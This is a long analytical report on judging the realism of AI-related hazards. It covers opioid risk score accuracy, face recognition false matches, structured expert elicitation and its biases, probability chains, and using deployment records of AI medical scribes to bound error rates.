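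These figures come from rebuilt models and use a 1% cut-off chosen for the calculation. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes NarxCare's overdose score as a number from 0 to 999, with user guides that recommend actions for different ranges. The number of patients a clinic treats as high-risk therefore depends on the cut-off its staff choose.

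Evidence from a live system arrived in 2026, although for a different product. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, followed 704,764 primary care patients who had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder when the study began. Epic, a company that makes health record software, had calculated a risk score for each of them. Over the next 12 months, 2,362 patients received that diagnosis or had an overdose, and the score had flagged only 185 of these. Anson, in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, gives the total number of flagged patients as 2,665. Scaled to the same population size, the two sets of results are:

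| Per 100,000 patients | Rebuilt models, top 1% | Epic's live score |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 378 |
| Flagged rightly | 110 | 26 |
| Flagged wrongly | 890 | 352 |
| Missed | 187 | 309 |

Some of the "wrong" flags may have been right, because flagged patients who had the disorder still count as errors if no doctor diagnosed it within the year. Even so, Epic's maker could have foreseen wrong flags. According to Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, the score was designed to allow many false positives, and doctors should expect only one in ten flagged patients to have a bad outcome.

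Such figures are easy to misreport. Anson gives a "false positive rate of 92.2%" for the high-risk group, but 92.2% is the share of real cases that the score missed (2,177 of 2,362). The false positive rate, as statisticians define it, is the share of healthy patients who were flagged, which is about 0.4%. The first link concerns how often a high score is wrong, so the relevant figure is the share of flags that were wrong, which is 93.1%.

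The best evidence on NarxCare itself is indirect. Wang and colleagues trained models on NarxCare's published inputs, using California's prescription database and a set of insurance claims. Between 1% and 32% of the patients their models flagged were true cases, compared with the 75% that NarxCare's maker reported. They do not claim that NarxCare's outputs are wrong, and their models predicted a slightly different outcome. In the California data, they counted patients as cases if they had received medication for opioid use disorder, which misses anyone who never got treatment.

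The sample used to train NarxCare's model could explain part of the gap. The maker trained it on over 5,000 people who had died of an overdose and 500,000 patients who had not, or about one overdose death for every 100 other patients. If the 75% also comes from that sample, a smaller share of flags would be right in a clinic where such deaths are rarer. With one death for every 1,000 other patients, a model that separated the two groups equally well would be right in about 23% of its flags.

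These studies leave little doubt that a low-risk patient can receive a high score, but they do not show how often NarxCare makes this mistake in practice.

### Whether anyone refuses treatment because of the score

A doctor might not refuse a patient who is among the 890 wrongly flagged, and might instead ignore the score, ask a few more questions or prescribe naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Multiplying 890 by the share of clinicians who refuse would give an estimate of how many patients are refused, but nobody has measured that share. One reason a doctor might refuse, according to Jatho and colleagues, is that the software also adds up the scores of a doctor's patients, which puts pressure on the doctor to avoid high scorers. This is plausible, but they offer no observations of doctors responding to that pressure.

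Later sources strengthen this link somewhat. McElfresh and colleagues cite studies in which some providers used prescription-database records to justify refusing treatment or discharging patients, and infer that some clinicians will use the NarxCare score the same way. Wang and colleagues write that reports of patients denied pain treatment because of the scores are "mounting", but give no count.

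A single incident report could settle whether such refusals happen, but only if it established that the clinician acted on the score, because clinicians can refuse for other reasons. The underlying prescription record might have alarmed the clinician on its own. Doctors have also abandoned patients or forced them off medication because of law enforcement surveillance and the threat of prosecution that comes with it, according to a California review that Jatho and colleagues cite in their notes.

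The vendor's documents make refusals more foreseeable. According to McElfresh and colleagues, NarxCare's marketing materials describe the score as only for "raising awareness", but its user guides recommend specific actions for particular score ranges. If the vendor cited the marketing materials in its defense, a refused patient's lawyer could cite the user guides in response.

Those score ranges might also allow a fairly easy test. Researchers with access to the scores could compare patients just below a boundary with those just above it. The two groups should be nearly identical in health and history, so a sudden rise in refusals at the boundary would be strong evidence that the score caused them.

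A trial would be better still. The US Veterans Health Administration has a tool, STORM, that helps staff decide whose treatment to review first, and researchers have used randomised designs to measure its effects on patients. McElfresh and colleagues found no comparable clinical evaluation of NarxCare. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for a trial in primary care that will track three prescribing practices over four months after a high-risk patient's first visit. The trial tests a different algorithm, so it could show that a flag can change prescribing, but not that NarxCare's flag does.

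### What happens to refused patients

A patient who is refused a prescription may find another doctor. If that doctor prescribes, the patient's record will show one more prescriber and possibly one more pharmacy. NarxCare's published inputs include both counts, so one wrong score could help produce the next. Nobody seems to have tested this loop, but someone with the prescription database could do so by following patients whose prescriptions stop suddenly.

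There is better evidence that losing access to opioids hurts people, although it concerns laws rather than scores. In *The economics of pain management*, Kilby (2016) compared states that introduced monitoring laws at different times and found that tighter prescribing led to more pain among hospital patients and more missed work among injured and disabled workers. This supports the step from lost treatment to pain and lost work, whatever caused the loss.

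Jatho and colleagues also suggest that desperate patients could turn to illegal drugs, where nobody checks the dose. Some refused patients may do this, but Kilby's findings on heroin are weak evidence for it. Heroin replaced prescription opioids in the short run, but she attributes this to a shrinking illicit supply of opioids, which suggests that the people who switched were mostly those already buying diverted pills. In the long run, demand for heroin fell when doctors prescribed less.

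### Why the national overdose trend proves little

Jatho and colleagues cite two national trends to support the idea that the scores could lead to deaths. As every state adopted a monitoring programme, opioid prescribing and the diversion of drugs to illegal use fell sharply, yet the overall rate of overdose deaths kept rising. They present this only as a possible unintended outcome.

These trends are about monitoring programmes, which began in the 1990s as plain databases, before anyone added machine-learning scores. Many other things changed over the same period, including the drugs people were taking. States with worsening overdose problems may also have tightened their programmes sooner, which would make the programmes look harmful even if they helped.

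More importantly, a national trend doesn't show what would have happened without the programmes. To estimate that, Kilby compares states, and she estimates that prescribing restrictions *reduced* opioid overdose deaths by about 12%. Jatho and colleagues cite her thesis when discussing error rates but don't mention this result. Her estimate is consistent with a rising national trend. If deaths rose from 100 to 150 but would have reached 170 without the restrictions, the restrictions cut deaths by about 12%.

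Kilby's estimate is also limited because it dates from 2016 and measures the effect of laws, not whether adding a score helps or harms. A net reduction in deaths would not make the hazard unrealistic, because a policy that saves many people can still injure the patient whom a pharmacist turned away.

The argument from trends also relies on a doubtful claim about what the score predicts. Jatho and colleagues say that the score's target is drug diversion, while its stated goal is to prevent addiction and overdoses. But NarxCare's 2023 documentation, published after their paper, describes a model trained on overdose deaths. Even the manuals they used describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death". NarxCare displays several scores, and the claim might be true of another one, but for the overdose score the mismatch between target and goal looks much smaller than they suggest.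 Access to the system's developers could have prevented this kind of error.

An analyst could record the first two links as well supported, the third as likely but unmeasured, and the fourth as open. The fifth is well supported for pain and lost work but weakly supported for overdoses on illegal drugs. This makes the hazard realistic enough to keep. The most useful next study would examine what clinicians do when they see a high score, while another accuracy study would add little.

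### The companion analysis of face recognition

Jatho and colleagues also applied STPA to face recognition in criminal investigations, with four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert. They studied patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and technical documentation, and could request limited access to the system for evaluation. They found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions.

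"Actual Perpetrator Not in Database", "False Match", "Investigator Improper Confidence in Results" and "Wrongful Warrant Issuance" are separate entries in the list, but they again belong to a single chain. In the researchers' scenario, the software picks out someone who merely looks like the person in a photograph. A witness wrongly confirms the match, and a judge issues a warrant for an innocent person's arrest.

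The error calculation covers only the false match. If a system with 99.9% accuracy checked each of New York City's 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them. Police normally search for one face at a time, so a count based on searches would be more useful. The FBI's photo system received almost 9,000 search requests a month between December 2017 and April 2019, so one error per 1,000 searches would mean about nine errors a month. One error per 1,000 *comparisons* would produce far more errors, because a single search can compare the photograph with millions of faces.

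Whether a false match leads to an arrest depends on the people who receive it. Jatho and colleagues report that some agencies have trained teams who verify the results, while in others a lone investigator uses the software with little or no training. The step from a false match to an investigator who trusts it is much more plausible in the second kind of agency. A police force that wants to dismiss the hazard would need evidence about its own investigators, such as records of how often they rejected the software's top match.

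## Asking experts, and how far their answers can be trusted

A police force may have no record of how often its investigators reject the software's top match, and nobody has measured how often pharmacists refuse patients because of a high risk score. Analysts who need to judge such links have to ask people. How far they can trust the answers depends on whom they ask and how.

### What each judge knows

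Four kinds of people could help to judge the missing allergy, and each sees a different part of the chain.

The safety analyst knows how accidents tend to happen and which questions to ask when using a method such as STPA, but she has probably never used the scribe with a patient waiting outside. The developer knows which errors turned up in testing and what changed in the latest version. The clinician knows what people actually do in the minute before they sign, but she only knows about the omissions she caught, because a note with one she missed looks correct to her. The patient knows what she said in the room and what happened to her afterwards. If she reads her note, she may be the first to notice that the allergy is missing, but she can't say how often this happens to other people.

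A team should put each question to someone who could have observed the answer. A developer can only guess whether clinicians read drafts before signing them. Clinicians know, but they may be reluctant to admit signing notes they haven't read. They may be more frank if they can answer anonymously and are asked about their colleagues.

AI companies do not always consult all these people. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One product manager said that the people whose expertise a project needs are generally not on its team, and that finding them and explaining the project takes time. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) draws on interviews with eight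 people who work on or teach the engineering of complex systems. One said that colleagues usually left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Another, a systems engineer, complained that other engineers might withhold details from a safety team they considered not technical enough.

### A procedure for asking

The procedure below draws on the group forecasting research reviewed in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) and on the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds.

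1. **Each judge writes a verdict alone.** The team describes the hazard and the deployment in a sentence or two, without showing its own chain. The judge writes down whether the hazard can occur there, how it would come about, and what she has seen herself.
2. **Each judge rates the links.** The team now shows its chain, and judges can add or correct links. For each link, they estimate how often it would happen if the earlier links already had. They give a lowest and a highest plausible figure before a best guess, and can answer "don't know".
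3. **The group discusses the disagreements.** Judges with the highest and lowest ratings explain what they based them on, and the most senior person speaks last.
4. **Each judge rates the links again, privately.** Anyone can change a rating or keep it.
5. **The team records the result, including dissent.** The hazard log gets the final ratings, the reasons, any minority view, and the evidence that could settle the matter.

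The judges use numbers because people interpret phrases such as "medium likelihood" very differently. They give the range before their best guess because a best guess acts as an *anchor*, a starting figure from which people adjust too little. A rating that a language model has already filled in could have the same effect.

Discussion is the riskiest step. Rae and Alexander explain that it works well for riddles, where everyone recognises the right answer once somebody says it. People can't recognise a correct risk estimate in this way, so a group may follow its most confident member. Discussion is still worthwhile because it can bring out information that only one person had. Suppose a doctor rates "the clinician signs without noticing the omission" at 0.02 and a nurse rates it at 0.4. Discussion may reveal that the doctor was thinking of morning appointments and the nurse of a crowded evening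 clinic. The average, 0.21, would describe neither setting, so the team should split the link in two.

Judges should not vote on whether the hazard can occur. If one of ten judges corrected such a note last week, that judge is right that it can, even if the other nine say it never happens.

### Whether expert estimates are accurate

Rae and Alexander asked whether experts can estimate the risk of major accidents, and whether elaborate ways of questioning them help. They reviewed existing evidence from psychology, economics, forecasting competitions and safety research, none of it about AI.

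Rae and Alexander found that a person's status is little reason to trust their estimate. In one study they cite, insurance underwriters, who dealt with population death rates at work, estimated them only slightly better than lay people did. Experts lose even this advantage when nobody knows the answer until later. They also tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. Rae and Alexander blame this partly on a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right, but an engineer who estimates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per year will never find out.

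They are more positive about experts who understand a specific mechanism, such as how a loaded structure behaves or how a fire spreads, and consider it plausible that these experts' judgements deserve special weight. By the same reasoning, a developer's account of why the scribe drops half-heard words deserves more weight than her estimate of how many patients this will injure.

Their review also supports asking several people. Combining forecasts "will almost always" give a better one, and a simple average is enough. Suppose a clinic has ten missing allergies a month, and two judges guess 4 and 18. Their errors are 6 and 8, but the average of their guesses is 11, which is wrong by only 1. Averaging helps here because the guesses fall on both sides of the truth, and nobody can tell beforehand whether they will. If the judges guess 2 and 4, the average is 3 and its error is 7, which is no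 better on average than picking one of the guesses at random.

More complicated ways of combining opinions have less support. Rae and Alexander cite a review that found over thirty papers on shipping accidents using expert opinions in Bayesian networks, which are models of how events influence each other's probabilities. None of the papers gave evidence that this improved accuracy. The evidence is mixed on splitting a question into smaller ones, as the procedure above does. Splitting lets different specialists answer different parts, but the split can be wrong, so judges should be free to correct the chain.

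These conclusions may be too pessimistic for the more common steps in an AI hazard. Rae and Alexander were concerned with rare disasters, whereas clinicians sign notes every day. A clinic that audits its notes and tells clinicians what they missed would give them the feedback that most risk experts lack.

### Weighting experts by a test

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts first answer *calibration questions* from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, the true answer will fall between her low and high values about nine times in ten.

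Each expert gets two scores, and their product determines her weight. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that, if her stated probabilities were right, the outcomes would differ from them at least as much as they did. *Informativeness* is higher for narrower ranges. An expert who says "between 0 and 1,000" every time may be accurate but tells the team little, while one whose narrow ranges usually miss gets little or no weight.

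Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested the method on 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects ranging from volcanoes to errors by flight crews. Only 133 experts passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy. The researchers set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions in each study and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

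The improvement came from narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, equal weighting did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce about two or three such studies. This is good evidence that some experts are better at expressing what they know, although it comes from the method's own developers.

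Skill on the test may not carry over to the question that matters. Rae and Alexander describe a long dispute about this, in which Bolger and Rowe argue that the test mostly measures skill at describing probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject could outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why calibration should not carry over.

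Calibration questions are fairly easy to write for a deployed AI system. A clinic could ask its judges how many of the last 200 drafts clinicians edited before signing, then look up the answer. But expert weights based on few questions can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, only eight experts ever received weight. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which 13 questions the researchers used. Most teams would do better to take a simple average and use the calibration questions to show judges how overconfident they are.

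### Three errors that experts share

People judge an event to be common if they can easily recall examples. In experiments published in 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, to estimate how often 41 causes of death occur. The participants overestimated the frequency of dramatic causes such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated quieter ones such as asthma and diabetes. Judges of AI hazards could easily make the same mistake. A clinician will probably remember the day the AI scribe invented a drug, but she can't remember a missing allergy that she never noticed. A recent accident makes a hazard easy to recall, and can also make the accident seem more predictable than it was.

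The second error is to overlook what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a *fault tree* for a car that would not start. A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. In one experiment, some experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Other mechanics saw the tree with three of the branches removed. They should have counted all the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they counted only about half there, and students counted even fewer.

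*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on the same effect, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely. This is why the first step of the procedure hides the team's chain. Judges who see it first may never think of a cause that the team forgot.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. A hazard list with separate lines for wrong drug names, wrong doses and wrong instructions, but only one for omissions, could therefore make omissions look like a minor problem.

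The third error is to judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, which cannot be right, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen.

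People are prone to this error when they judge loss scenarios, because the scenarios are detailed stories. A team that writes a chain of six plausible links may believe in it more with each link, even though each added link can only make the chain less likely.

### Multiplying along the chain

Rating the links separately and multiplying the results can correct the third error, but multiplication can also go badly wrong. Suppose the judges give these ratings for patients who mention a new allergy:

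- The scribe's draft omits the allergy: 0.3.
- The clinician signs without noticing an omission: 0.2.
- A later doctor relies on an incomplete note and prescribes a drug that the patient is allergic to: 0.1.

The product is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or six patients in 1,000. That is correct if the links are independent, meaning that one link does not make the next any more or less likely. In general, the formula is:

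P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third factors are probabilities *given* that the earlier links have happened. Judges who rate each link on its own, as an average over all patients, are estimating different probabilities.

In practice, links often share a cause. Suppose one patient in five goes to a short-staffed clinic, where people talk over each other, clinicians sign hurriedly and the next doctor is just as rushed. Suppose also that the links are independent within each kind of clinic.

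| Link | Short-staffed clinics | Other clinics | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft omits the allergy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clinician signs without noticing | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Later doctor prescribes the drug | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.168 | 0.0005 | 0.034 |

The averages for the three links are the same as before, but the full chain now affects 34 patients in 1,000 instead of six. Almost all of them are in the short-staffed clinics. Judges who estimated the probability of each link given the earlier ones would have answered 0.3, 0.4 and about 0.28, which multiply to the correct 0.034.

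Dependence can also lower the answer, as in the earlier example of doctors who ignore the risk score for exactly the cancer patients it gets wrong. Someone who knows just the three averages for the missing allergy can conclude only that the answer is between 0 and 0.1, the probability of the least likely link.

Engineers have the same difficulty in systems without AI. Fault trees are limited partly because their basic events are not always independent (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2023). *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) discusses a case in which engineers assumed independence when they calculated a pressure tank's probability of failure. A later analysis that allowed for some dependence showed that their estimate was too low.

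Errors in the ratings multiply too. If each of three ratings is half what it should be, their product is an eighth of the true value, so analysts should treat the result as a rough guide to priority. Neither figure for the missing allergy would justify calling the hazard unrealistic, because a health system with 2,000 such patients a year would expect 12 injuries a year by the first figure and 68 by the second.

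### Reasons not to look

A good procedure achieves little if the people following it would rather not find problems. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed said companies reward product teams for launching products, and an AI ethics analyst described her field as "work that can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but where reviews are optional, some teams use them more than others.

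Liability gives people another reason to hold back. Martelaro and colleagues report that organisations have been discouraged from looking for hazards so that they can avoid blame. They approached 37 people to get eight interviews, and two participants asked to see the questions first so they could get approval to talk. Where liability depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, a company may gain little by not looking, but an employee deciding whether to write down an awkward hazard may worry more about leaving an email trail than about the legal test.

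One participant described an incentive in the opposite direction at a former employer, where employees could report potential failures and received a bonus if a failure they had reported later occurred. The scheme rewards people for speaking up, and they learn which of their predictions came true. But if the company prevents a failure because of a warning, the employee who gave it gets nothing. Employees also risk nothing by reporting dozens of far-fetched hazards in the hope that one happens. A company could fix the first problem by also paying for reports that lead to a safeguard, once someone has confirmed that the hazard could occur.

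Even well-motivated practitioners found likelihood hard to judge. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that you may not know whether a risk is "10% likely, 90% likely". Another interviewee said they lacked fast feedback on their actions, an obstacle that Rae and Alexander also identify.

Both studies are small and date from 2022, so they can't show how common these problems are today. Martelaro and colleagues do not say how many of their eight participants described pressure to avoid looking. Still, one credible account is enough to show that such pressure exists, and a team can ask whether its own organisation has it.

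### How far AI experts agree

The largest recent exercise of this kind is a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 broad kinds of AI risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each expert gave detailed ratings only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

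The experts agreed most at the extremes. The researchers counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. 81% of ratings met this standard when the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this gap, because experts who differ about how extreme a vulnerability is will all answer 5, the highest option.

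The experts agreed much less about severity. Each spread 100 percentage points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, with the top level meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. But individual experts' probabilities of catastrophe differed sharply, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

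The figures could have been wrong even if the experts had agreed. Rae and Alexander point out that experts who disagree widely can't all be accurate, but experts who agree may all be wrong in the same direction. The Delphi panel could have shared a bias, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The method also encourages convergence by showing people what their peers think. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record do.

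A clinic can use the study to find kinds of risk missing from its list, such as "overreliance and unsafe use", which would include signing drafts unread. Whether its own clinicians do this has to be established separately. The experts ranked that risk 20th for severity worldwide, but a hazard can be minor globally and still be the most pressing one in a particular clinic.

Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disputes about who is vulnerable, which are largely factual and could be settled by better evidence, from disputes about who is responsible, which are largely about values. This distinction is useful for a team with a split verdict. An audit can show whether clinicians read their drafts, but not whether the clinic or the scribe's maker ought to prevent the omission.

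## Checking hazards against the record of the deployed system

Once a system is in use, analysts can check what experts believe about it against what has happened. A clinic that has used an AI scribe for a year has thousands of drafts and signed notes, a log of edits, and perhaps a few complaints. Analysts can use such records, called *deployment evidence*, to confirm some links in a loss scenario much more easily than others.

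### What each kind of record can confirm

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and near-miss reports | That a link, or the whole chain, has occurred | Anything that nobody noticed or reported |
| Logs | What the software and its users did, and when | Why they did it, and whether the content was right |
| Audits of outputs | How often an error occurs in the outputs checked | What happened to people afterwards |
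| User complaints | Kinds of problem that the team had not imagined | How common the problem is |
| Mandatory reports | Severe outcomes | Near misses, and harm below the legal threshold |
| Incidents in similar systems | That this type of system can produce the hazard | Whether local settings or safeguards prevent it |

One incident is enough to show that a hazard is possible, but it supports only the causal chain that produced it. Suppose a patient reports an allergy and the signed note doesn't mention it. According to the log, the AI scribe included the allergy, but the clinician accidentally deleted the line. The hazard has occurred, because the signed record lacks a reported allergy. But the incident does not support a chain that begins with the scribe omitting the allergy, and a better scribe would not have prevented it.

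A near miss confirms only the steps in a hazard that happened before someone intervened. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe catching the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in an AI scribe's draft after a patient mentioned having cancer. This is evidence that a scribe can write an instruction outside the doctor's specialty, and that a doctor caught it once. It doesn't show how many similar lines other doctors have signed.

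Logs showing that users left an AI system's output unedited don't prove that they approved it without reading it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers a pilot of an AI scribe at UC Davis Health in California. The vendor's data on 960 notes showed that physicians had left 14.9% of them completely unedited. But when physicians in the same pilot checked 356 drafts, they had no concerns about 68% of them, so a careful reader would also have left many notes unedited.

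To find out whether a clinician missed an omission, someone has to compare the recording of the visit with the draft and the signed note. This may only be possible for a short time. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a Hawaiian pilot in which the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. If a patient had an allergic reaction four months after her visit, investigators would have the note but not the recording.

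When reporting is mandatory, fewer people choose not to report, but the requirement usually covers only serious events. UK law, for instance, requires hospitals to report certain radiation errors in radiotherapy. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, expect treatment of the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body to qualify. If staff notice such a mistake before they switch on the beam, it may never appear in the mandatory record, although analysts would have learned almost as much from it.

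### The arithmetic of silence

Often the record contains no incident that matches the hazard. How much this should reassure analysts depends on how many times people have used the system and what share of incidents they would have reported.

Suppose the hazard occurs in a proportion p of uses, and that the uses are independent of each other. The probability of no events in n uses is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this probability to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

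p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 notes without a missing allergy, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missing allergies is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 notes would be less than 5%. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero.

This calculation assumes that someone notices and reports every missing allergy. If people report only a share r of them, each use produces a *reported* event with probability p × r, and the bound becomes:

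p ≈ 3/(n × r)

With r = 0.1, the bound for 10,000 notes rises to 0.3%. Thirty notes could omit an allergy, and it would still not be very surprising if nobody had reported any of them.

Even r = 0.1 may be generous. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, cite hospital studies, none about AI, with very different reporting rates. Nurses estimated that staff report between 25% and 63% of medication errors. But when researchers searched patients' records systematically, they found that the reporting system had captured only about 6% of adverse events. In another study, spontaneous reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. For 10,000 notes and no reports, these rates would give:

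| Share of events reported | Upper bound on the rate | Missing allergies that could be in the 10,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 30 |
| 6% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1% | 3% | 300 |

The product n × r is roughly the number of notes that somebody has effectively checked, so a small audit can provide stronger evidence than a long period without reports. If an auditor compares 300 recordings with their notes and finds no omissions, the bound is 1%, assuming she would have spotted them all. Receiving no reports on 10,000 notes with a reporting rate of 1% is weaker evidence, because it is equivalent to checking only about 100 notes.

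Analysts should count only the notes in which the hazard could have arisen. If only 200 of the 10,000 patients mentioned a new allergy, the bound for those patients is 3/200, or 1.5%, with full reporting and 15% with r = 0.1. The possible number of missing allergies is still 3 or 30, but the bound on the risk to a patient who mentions one is 50 times higher than in the first calculation.

Clinicians can't report omissions they never noticed, so the reporting rate r could be close to zero for allergies missing from signed notes. If so, the formula gives no useful limit on how often these omissions happen, and a lack of reports is almost no evidence that they are rare.

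The assumption that uses are independent can fail too. Omissions may be concentrated in a few noisy, short-staffed clinics, and 10,000 uneventful notes from quiet clinics would not put an upper bound on the omission rate in the noisy ones.

### Why updates and new patients weaken the record

Suppose that after those first 10,000 notes, the vendor replaces the model that writes the drafts. The clinic produces 500 more notes, again with no reported omissions. Only 500 of its 10,500 notes come from the new model, so even with full reporting, the bound on that model's omission rate is 0.6%, 20 times the old one.

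The clinic could also count the old notes if it had good reason to think that the update didn't affect how the scribe handles allergies, but it may struggle to find out. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) describe vendors' algorithms as often proprietary and continuously changing, and conclude that independent testing has to continue after launch. They compared two commercial scribes and found different patterns of error, with omissions making up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Two versions of the same product could also differ.

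The researchers had people read scripts based on real consultations aloud to each scribe, then looked for errors in the drafts. A clinic could do the same with little effort by keeping a few dozen scripts, including several in which a patient mentions an allergy in passing, and repeating the test after every update. This would not measure a rare error precisely, but it could reveal that an update had made the scribe much worse before patients were affected.

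A new group of patients causes the same difficulty even if the software hasn't changed. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, cites a study in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients during home healthcare visits. That study did not test complete scribes, but a scribe can only summarise the words it has transcribed. Kuhn has similar concerns about patients with atypical speech and those who need an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) used simulated consultations to study interpreted visits. If a clinic has only used its scribe with fluent English speakers, the relevant n is zero when it starts using the scribe for interpreted visits.

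How carefully people check a system's output and report errors can also change. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, because a shift could be an early sign that they are reviewing notes less carefully. Suppose reports of omissions halve during an AI scribe's second year. The scribe may have improved, or clinicians may have come to trust it and stopped checking for omissions.

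Some AI use never enters the official record of a deployment. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in England that took place when many clinicians were already using other scribes informally and pasting the results into patients' records. A hospital that audited only the scribe it had bought would miss errors from the others.

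### How well hazard lists anticipate incidents

Three healthcare studies compared lists of predicted hazards with what had gone wrong in the same service. None involved AI, but they give some idea of what a careful team can overlook.

In the study by Shebl and colleagues, two teams at English teaching hospitals each used FMEA to list what could go wrong when staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports and found 22 eligible for comparison. The teams had foreseen 13. Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, which were also the most commonly reported failure. A senior doctor who reviewed the list afterwards pointed out that it left out checking for allergies.

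Gilmore and Rowbottom found a similar gap at a UK cancer centre. A team of seven listed 36 ways in which lung radiotherapy could fail, but 13 of the 38 incidents that staff reported over two years did not match any of them. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. In two others, staff had not taken required weekly images. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that the team had mostly discussed people doing something wrong, rather than doing nothing or acting late.

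Both teams therefore had trouble imagining omissions, which are also the most common error researchers have found in AI scribes. STPA might help because it makes analysts ask, for each action, what happens if someone doesn't take it or takes it too late. Neither study tested STPA, so this is only a reasonable guess.

The radiotherapy comparison may also make the list look better than it is. The lead researcher drafted it using the centre's earlier risk assessments, which may already have reflected past incidents, and he then did the matching himself. A team could test its own method more strictly by hiding the incident reports from the people who write the list and having someone else do the matching.

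*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. Five others, matched by profession, used a structured brainstorming method called SWIFT and found 61. Even counting partial matches, fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group considered most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list.

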